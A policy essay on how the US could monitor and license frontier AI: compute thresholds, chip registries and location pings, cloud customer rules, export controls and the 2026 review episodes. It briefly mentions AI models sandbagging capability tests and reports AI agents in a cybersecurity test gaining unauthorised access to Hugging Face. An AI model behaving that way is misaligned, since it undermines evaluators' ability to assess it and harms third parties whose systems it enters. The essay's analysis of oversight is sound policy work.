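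A falling threshold loses its main political advantage, the exemption of small companies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that fell threefold each year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $2.6 million, which many start-ups could afford, and chips will keep getting cheaper. Belfield describes the opposite aim, a threshold that rises so that it covers only a few leading systems. Heim and Koessler suggest that it could rise automatically if it were set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at any time.

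Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. In three years, a threshold tied to the largest runs would rise 125-fold and one tied to a fixed capability would fall 27-fold, so two thresholds that started at the same number would end up more than 3,000 times apart. No single number can track both for long, so legislators have to decide which risk the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should fall as that ability takes less compute, unless defences improve as well. One meant to catch the unknown abilities of the newest models should rise with the largest runs.

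### A poor proxy, or a good first filter?

Hooker argues that compute predicts risk too poorly for hard-coded thresholds to work. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models (13 billion parameters or fewer) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Two models with the same training compute can also pose different risks if only one developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

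These comparisons prove somewhat less than Hooker suggests. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more data. Newer models also beat older ones partly because methods have improved, and a regulator can allow for that by revising the threshold. Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer, because researchers cannot reliably say which abilities will appear at which scale. They therefore cannot show that 10^26 is safer than 10^27 or more dangerous than 10^25.

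Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Training compute correlates with a model's accuracy at predicting text, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They call compute a "very crude proxy" and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similarly simple screen, giving extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

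This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because the developer can show that its model is safe and drop the extra precautions. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody will test. It also works better for reporting duties than for measures meant to slow AI. If a government bans training above a certain amount of compute, a developer cannot train a model and then show that it is safe.

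### Company size, spending and measured capability

A revenue test is easy to apply and changes little when training methods improve. But it misses a well-funded developer that has not yet sold anything, and it can cover companies that earn their money outside AI. Anthropic tried to deal with both problems in its June 2026 framework, which would cover a developer that trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

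The spending test covers a developer before it has customers. It also counts the experiments and internal research that a training threshold leaves out. But it measures the company rather than any particular model, so a small company that distils a dangerous model would escape it.

Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill based on this framework. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His fear would be reasonable if 10^25 FLOP were the only test, but under the framework's second test, the rules wouldn't apply to a start-up without large AI revenues or a billion-dollar research budget.

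Measured capability is closest to what regulators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. But testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company might choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them. A model might even hold back on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts the FLOP count for better methods, but advised regulators against it because there is no agreed way to measure it.

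Capability tests also come too late to decide whether a training run should start. A workable rule could use compute or spending to identify developers in advance, then use tests to decide which requirements apply to each finished model. It would cover distilled models only if those developers also had to test their smaller models.

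## Monitoring chips, data centres and cloud customers

A compute threshold works only if the government learns when a developer crosses it. Developers can report this themselves, but officials would want a way to verify the reports. Chipmakers know who bought the chips, owners know how large their clusters are, and cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules on large clusters and on cloud customers, but it apparently had not finalized either when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

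### Registering chips

A registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The chipmaker would report the serial number and the buyer at the time of sale, and owners would report when they moved, resold or scrapped the chip. Owners might also have to confirm their holdings once a year. Nvidia alone could supply the first entry for most chips.

The United States appears to have no such registry for chips at home, but partial versions are emerging abroad. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 requires American companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil to report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia also plans to make data centres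 disclose their chip imports and power use.

A registry would not show what anyone does with a chip, and it would miss chips sold before it began unless their owners declared them. Small errors would also matter. If a registry covered five million chips as fast as the H100 and 1% of the entries were wrong, someone who gathered those 50,000 chips in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

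Inspectors would therefore have to visit data centres and count the chips, though they could check just a sample. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

### Checking where chips are

Visits are slow, so Congress is considering requiring chips to verify their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The department could choose on-site audits, statements by the companies that hold the chips, or electronic location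 checks. Chipmakers would also have to pass on credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Governments could check roughly where a chip is by timing a signal, or "ping". A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message came from no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, and timing the signal from several places narrows the area. The check does not identify the chip's user or the job it is running, and it fails if the chip is switched off or someone extracts the key.

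Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private than their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had said publicly that such tracking might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the representatives' reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing. But Nvidia's new tracking requirement for some overseas cloud companies suggests at least a basic version is practical.

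How much the law would achieve depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. A company's statement is reliable only if the company is trustworthy. Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because the "periodic" visits in the text would let an owner prepare.

The bill is one of three that congressional leaders have cleared for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence package. Eastland's unnamed sources said in early December that the bill's text had changed little. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

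### Reports on training runs and large clusters

Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. Developers had to report on their training plans, how they protected their training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and their red-team safety tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

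BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about work they had done or planned to do in the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

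The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, but it did not estimate what those hours would cost. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a separate BIS proposal about cloud customers, puts the cost of a lawyer's time at $157 an hour. At that rate, the 5,000 hours would cost $785,000, or about 0.2% of the $390 million that renting chips for a single 10^26 run might cost. Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, these reports would hardly have slowed anyone down.

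But the reports could have arrived late. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 100-day run immediately would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July. It could then have taken 30 days to answer questions, by which time the run would have been over for nearly three weeks. This would probably have been rare, since developers tend to plan such large runs months ahead.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was also high. It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach it at the chip's peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, but 29,000 can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. BIS could therefore have received a developer's report of a large run without a report from the cluster's owner to compare it with. If the owner did report, BIS would have known the cluster's size but not how the company divided the cluster's time between training, research and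 inference.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. BIS appears not to have finalised it before Trump revoked the order two months later. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left in place the law BIS had relied on, the Defense Production Act of 1950. That act lets the president demand information from companies, and inspect their records and premises, to assess whether industry can support national defence. A later president could use it to order a new survey.

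### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Cloud companies hold billing and usage records for the developers that rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Airlines already play such a role, since they check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. A cloud company could similarly protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers tell the government, and cut off those that break the rules.

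The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule of January 2024 would have introduced part of this. It would have required cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers, including anyone who owned at least 25% of such a customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify each year that their checks were up to date. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run similar checks or lose their supplier.

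The rule also covered AI training. If a cloud company knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to report the customer and the existence of the training run. "Knew" included being aware that this was highly probable. BIS planned to set the compute threshold later.

The rule would not have required cloud companies to report American customers, whatever the size of the models they trained, and it left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. It would also have done little where the cloud company was itself the developer. Several leading developers run their own data centres, so no outside supplier can check their claims. Heim and colleagues want a cloud company's internal use to count in the same way as a customer's, but a company's report on itself is weaker evidence than a supplier's report on a buyer.

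The official estimate of the rule's cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The low figure was based on 25 affected companies. The high figure also included all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that most of them probably did not sell cloud computing. Both figures were based on each company opening only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which looks low for the largest cloud companies. At the estimated $39 per check, a company that opened a million such accounts a year would pay $39 million.

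i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, that the standards for checking customers were too vague, and that providers often lacked the information the rule assumed they had. The first complaint seems fair, since the definition took in services that merely speed up websites or relay internet traffic. Others had warned at an earlier stage that skilled criminals would get around identity checks and that foreign customers would move to foreign suppliers. A rule limited to customers renting thousands of AI chips would avoid most of the cost, because there are few of them and their suppliers usually know them well.

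The know-your-customer rule has been pending since the comment period closed in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed its status as "processing consultation". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explained that the rule had two legal sources. The requirement to report AI training came from Biden's order and lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still finish that part of the rule.

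### Rented chips overseas

The Commerce Department turned to cloud customers again in its interim rule of 16 November 2026, this time using export controls to limit Chinese companies' rental of restricted chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this rental trade had made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

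Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is around 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these would perform nearly 10^25 FLOP in a year. The cluster threshold that BIS proposed in 2024 was about 135 times higher.

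The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid by spreading the work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Katten explains that if a data centre withholds this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The limit also applies when an intermediary trains models for a restricted company. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

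The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. It now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

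### What could be used at home

Of the measures described here, only the reports under the 2023 order covered American developers directly. The government would not learn about an American company training a model in Virginia through the interim rule or the Chip Security Act, and would not have learned about it through the unfinished know-your-customer rule.

Some of the methods would still work domestically. Under a domestic rule, regulators could count computing power across linked sites, identify the company that ultimately benefits as well as the immediate customer, and require suppliers to obtain records from the data centres they sell to. Heim and colleagues suggest extending customer records to the American developers that use the most compute. Location checks would add less domestically because officials can already find large data centres, but the checks could help keep a registry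 accurate.

The records are most useful in combination. A run on 29,000 chips for 100 days uses about 70 million chip-hours. If a developer reported that run but its cloud company had billed it for 140 million chip-hours, officials would know to ask about the other 70 million. The developer might have used them for failed experiments, serving customers or a second model, and billing records alone could not show which.

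### Checking what a cluster is running

Cloud companies already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's code. These records would not show what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues also list making the classification hard to fool as an unsolved problem.

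Inspectors could also check the total against electricity use. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 37 megawatts, or 89 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. A data centre full of H100s that used only 10 gigawatt-hours in that time could not have completed the run. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so inspectors would need to know which chips were installed. The pattern of electricity use is a weaker clue to the type of work. A long training run tends to draw steady power for weeks, while the power used to serve the public rises and falls during the day. But a company can do both at once, and a model writing training data all night may look much like a training run.

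Chip attestation would give more direct evidence. The chip or its server takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. An inspector then compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. This works only if the inspector knows what the approved program does, and a developer that changes its code every day would constantly need new approvals. Attestation also requires trust in the hardware and in whoever controls the keys.

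To allow spot checks, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns them on trusted chips and compares the results. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them, rerunning 60 would expose at least one false interval about 95% of the time and add 6% to the compute bill. Large runs do not always repeat exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up, so the inspector has to tolerate some mismatch. The check covers only the work that the developer declares, so officials would still need the registry, power readings and inspections to find a secret run on other chips.

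Cloud companies can already measure usage, because they bill for it, and meters can measure power. Heim and colleagues expect that proving detailed facts about a job without exposing it will take more research, and they noted in 2024 that robust spot checks had not been developed under either the American order or the EU's AI Act. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a verification consortium. For now, a government could check a limit on total compute reasonably well when the developer rents its chips from an independent company. It could not yet check rules about what goes into a model, and chips that enforce a usage limit themselves are even further off.

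### Privacy and trade secrets

BIS described the information it proposed to collect from companies as "extremely sensitive". A leak could show rivals when a company planned to train its next model, or show thieves how it protected its last one. Cloud customers worry that their provider would pass information about them to the government. Safeguards can reduce both risks, but usually by limiting the information officials receive.

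| Safeguard | Whom or what it protects | What it costs in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A legal ban on publishing companies' reports | Developers' plans and security measures | Outsiders cannot check whether officials read the reports correctly |
| Sharing only the amount and broad type of compute | Code, training data and models | Officials cannot confirm what data went in or which tests the developer ran |
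| Covering only very large customers | Ordinary businesses and individuals | Officials may miss a customer that divides its work among several suppliers |
| Verifying foreign customers only | Americans' privacy | Officials miss domestic developers and foreign ones that use an American front company |
| Keeping records for only two years after an account closes | Former customers | Later investigations may lack evidence |
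| Confidential computing, which could let a customer prove facts about a job while keeping its contents secret | Code, data and models | Officials must trust the hardware, and the methods are unproven for very large runs |

The Defense Production Act already provides the first safeguard. It prohibits the government from publishing what companies report under it unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

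A rule based on a compute threshold depends on the total compute used, so a government enforcing one loses little useful information if it receives only totals. Heim and colleagues' approach therefore addresses most trade-secret objections reasonably well, although a competitor could infer from even a total how ambitious the next model is. The approach works poorly if the government wants to know whether a model was trained on dangerous biological data.

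If the rule covers only very large customers, a developer could escape it by splitting its usage among five suppliers, since each sees only its own share. A central office could add up the usage, but its database would show the size and timing of every major AI project in the country, which would make it a prime target for spies. When BIS proposed its quarterly reports in 2024, it was still asking the public how it should store them.

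## Licensing training runs, data centres and model releases

A licensing rule lets a government stop a training run or a release, which monitoring alone does not. No American statute appears to require a licence for either, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to delay a launch. How much licensing slows AI depends mainly on which activities need a licence and how long the regulator may take to decide.

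### Four things a government could license

| What needs the licence | What the regulator examines | Similar licence elsewhere | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its managers, security and safety record | Bank charter | A reckless project at a respectable company |
| The data centre | Its owner, chips, security and customer records | Operating licence for a nuclear plant | What customers do with the chips |
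| The training run | The model's expected abilities, the security of the run and the plan for tests | Permission for a rocket launch | Dangerous models below the compute threshold |
| The release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Drug approval | Theft, accidents and internal use before release |

A developer licence mostly slows newcomers, since established companies only have to keep the one they have. A data centre licence affects the most activity, since it covers research and serving customers as well as training, while a training-run licence delays only the next model.

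A release licence slows the spread of a model more than it slows progress, because the developer can keep using the model internally, even to help build its successor. The licence also doesn't prevent harm during testing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes how, in July, a large number of AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. METR reported in August that OpenAI was running those agents in a cybersecurity test at the time. Release licences matter most for models whose developers publish the weights, because a regulator cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

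### Belfield's phased regime

Belfield proposes a domestic regime that would tighten in four phases as AI became more capable. Companies would first have to notify the government before a very large training run. That requirement could become a compulsory risk assessment and eventually pre-approval, which governments already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The second phase would cover protection against theft and sabotage. In the third, the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports, and inspectors might check that nobody had tampered with the chips. In the last phase, independent testers would examine finished models, and the regulator could block a release until the developer ran more tests, added safeguards or retrained the model.

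The security phase could be the strictest. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 means protection against the most capable states. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached SL3, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator that demanded SL4 on the first day would have banned large training runs until the companies reached that level.

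To enforce this, Belfield would make access to the newest chips depend on compliance. A developer that refused oversight could not build up the stock of chips that a leading model requires, and cloud companies would have to refuse to serve it. This is a stronger threat than a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business, but it would work slowly because the developer could keep using the chips it already had. If the developer started level with its rivals and their stocks grew fivefold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, it would have a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for his scheme.

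### One training run, from application to decision

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days, which would take about 290,000 H100s. No government appears to license training runs in this way, so the deadlines here are illustrative.

The developer would give notice 90 days before it plans to start the training run, stating the amount of compute, the dates and the location. It would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. The evidence would include forecasts of the model's abilities based on smaller models, a description of the run's security and a plan for tests. Outside assessors would look for flaws in the argument, and the forecasts are likely to be its weakest part.

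The regulator then approves the run, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as stronger protection for the weights. What happens if it misses its deadline matters a great deal. An American drug company may begin human trials 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. The builder of a nuclear plant has to wait for an answer, however long that takes. If the review takes R days and the developer applies L days before the planned start, the delay is R − L, or zero if that is negative:

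- 60-day review, application 90 days ahead: no delay.
- 120-day review, application 90 days ahead: 30 days' delay.
- No deadline: the regulator can delay the run for as long as it likes.

A competent regulator working to a firm deadline might barely delay a training run that the developer had planned months ahead. Late changes would cause more trouble, because a developer that found a better method a week before the start would have to use the old one or apply again.

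Belfield also wants evaluations during training. This run uses 10^25 FLOP a day, so it reaches 10^26 on day 10, and its total then doubles by day 20, day 40 and day 80. Since capability tends to rise each time compute multiplies, the regulator would learn more from tests on those four days than from tests at equal intervals. Pausing for a week at each test would lengthen the run from 100 days to 128. The developer could instead keep training during the tests, but a week's training would add 70% to the model's compute after the first test and only 9% after the last, so the regulator has more reason to insist on the early pauses. Tests of a partly trained model can still miss abilities that later refinement brings out, so the regulator would need to test the finished model too.

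If the model failed a test, or the developer used more compute than it had declared, the regulator would suspend the licence and order the data centre to stop the training run. A mistaken suspension would delay the developer, but it would be much easier to repair than a mistaken release because the developer could resume training from a saved copy of the model.

The developer also needs a way to appeal. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks a legal basis, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. The blog post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls 90 days longer than an entire product cycle. A workable licensing system would therefore require the regulator to give written reasons and an expert panel to hear appeals within a couple of weeks, with the courts as a last resort.

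### What the United States did in 2026

Concerns about cybersecurity led the American government to consider reviewing model releases. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and White House officials began drafting an order on reviewing such models. They invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled it hours beforehand. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) links the cancellation to phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

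President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The order's full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. It contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

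Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Just Security notes that the order does not state the purpose of the 30 days, though press reports suggest officials would use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. The order sets no limit on the time between release to partners and release to the public, so the process could take much longer than a month. It expressly rules out creating a mandatory licence, and it gives companies no rights enforceable in court.

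Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Everyone else lost access too, probably because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

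According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Commerce formally decided on the ban, but the decision resulted from a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban and to have had little influence on the outcome.

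OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, the company limited the launch to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July, according to a report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The White House then announced that it had finished the review framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose the contents, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October,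 according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal journal Lawfare. The White House appears to have kept it secret since.

### Is this licensing?

In Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the arrangement de facto licensing, an argument he makes at length for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a leading model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it. Export controls gave the voluntary framework its force, since OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its products. People on the right agree, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the same two cases as proof that the order created an involuntary system of pre-approval.

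Tillipman points out that the government also has leverage over the leading developers because they all want to sell to it. An agency could give bidders extra credit for taking part in the reviews and later make participation a condition of the contract. Federal cloud security rules developed this way. They began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical necessity for anyone selling cloud services to the government, and eventually became law. Contractors can also pass such terms on to their suppliers, so a developer that never signs a federal contract may still have to accept them.

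CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order very differently, as a timid measure that shows how much influence opponents of regulation still have. That is a fair description of the text, but officials' later actions matter more. Conner's account fits the Anthropic case well, but the OpenAI case is less clear because outsiders don't know what would have happened if the company had refused.

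A normal licence also protects its holder, with published criteria and a right to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the restrictions without those protections. Both episodes concerned releases and lasted less than three weeks, and neither seems to have stopped a training run or reduced anyone's compute. They show that the government can keep a model from the public at short notice, but they probably did little to slow AI development.

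Since September the administration has moved back towards self-regulation. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the government reviews ordered in June. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

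Some groups outside government want Congress to replace these improvised powers with a statute. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, also wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

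### Drugs, reactors and AI models

Before the June order, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. CSIS reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected.

Drug approval works partly because a company cannot sell a drug until it produces evidence, which gives it a strong reason to run good trials. The company tests the drug on a few people first and then on hundreds or thousands, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator knows which disease the drug should treat and can count how many patients recover or suffer side effects, and the pill stays the same after approval.

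In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that this system would transfer easily to AI. They argue that the product is hard to define, because a developer can update a model every few weeks and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a fresh approval. The harms are also much more uncertain than a drug's, because testers may not know what to look for. An AI model's risks can spread more widely than a drug's side effects, which mostly affect the patient who took it, and many companies may share responsibility for a single AI product. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and they expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to solve some of these problems.

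This suggests starting with dangers that testers can measure. The NSA's classified test covers only hacking, where a model either breaks into a practice system or fails to. That makes the test a more plausible basis for approval than a general finding that a model is safe.

Nuclear licensing offers a better comparison for data centres. Reactors and data centres both stay in one place, and inspectors can visit them and count what is inside. The physics of a reactor is well understood, and its operator must show that the plant can withstand a defined set of accidents. Even so, licensing two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012. At the recent rate of fivefold annual growth, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs would grow 625-fold in four years.

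### Expertise, capture and newcomers

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that the government has the technical expertise to run a licensing system. They also warn that the regulator could come to serve the interests of the companies it regulates (regulatory capture), and that licences could keep new competitors out.

Expertise may be the easiest of these problems to solve, because a government can hire testers or pay outside ones. In the Mythos decision, though, CAISI had capable staff but no law obliged anyone to listen to them. A licensing statute would also have to give the technical findings some weight, for instance by requiring the regulator to explain in writing any decision that went against them.

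The events of 2026 strengthen the warning about capture. Phone calls from technology leaders helped to stop a signing ceremony, and business leaders took part in the struggle over Mythos. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview of the August framework largely left out open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can design its model to pass, which gives it an advantage over newcomers who have to guess. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the public will not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the names of the trusted partners. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat".

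Politicians could also capture the licensing process. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves a model from a company his family has invested in and holds back a rival's. It also fears that officials could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers before approving its release. Belfield's regime would make such abuse more dangerous, because the same government would control access to chips.

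Supporters of licensing can reply that secrecy and informality caused much of the trouble. Officials could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press compares this with export controls on chips, where the government publishes the processor speeds that bring a chip under the rules. Public criteria, firm deadlines and access to the courts would make favouritism harder to hide, although none would stop a company from hiring former regulators.

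A high compute threshold would exempt most newcomers from licensing, as it does under reporting rules. If an application cost $5 million to prepare, it would add 1.3% to the roughly $390 million that a developer might pay to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the regulator lowered the threshold each year, the same $5 million would soon exceed the cost of the smallest training runs that needed a licence.

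### Accredited private auditors

The government could instead leave the testing to private auditors and supervise them. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and accredit assessors, while the NSA supplies classified threat information in a confidential annex. No single office would then have early access to every leading model, which would also make the system a less attractive target for spies.

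The September Accord contains a weaker version. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois will require audits by law, and a draft federal bill would have CAISI license the auditors.

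An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies and setting the fees. The draft federal bill would require developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations, so it would have little effect on the pace of AI unless customers, insurers or courts acted on the findings.

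### When a licence speeds AI up

Licensing with predictable deadlines can delay a release less than unpredictable government requests do. OpenAI lost twelve days because of a request that had no basis in a published rule. If officials had offered a fixed 30-day review that the company could begin while it finished its own tests, it might have launched on the planned date. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) suggested that a final framework could end weeks of uncertainty. Because the White House kept the framework secret, it could end that uncertainty only for the companies that received it.

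Developers benefit most from knowing what a regulator will require before they begin training. Suppose a developer is about to spend $390 million on renting chips and sees a 10% chance that the government will block the finished model. Its expected loss is $39 million, before counting lost sales. A regulator could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which tests the model must pass, as the FDA sometimes does with the design of a drug trial. Investors might then fund a run they would otherwise avoid.

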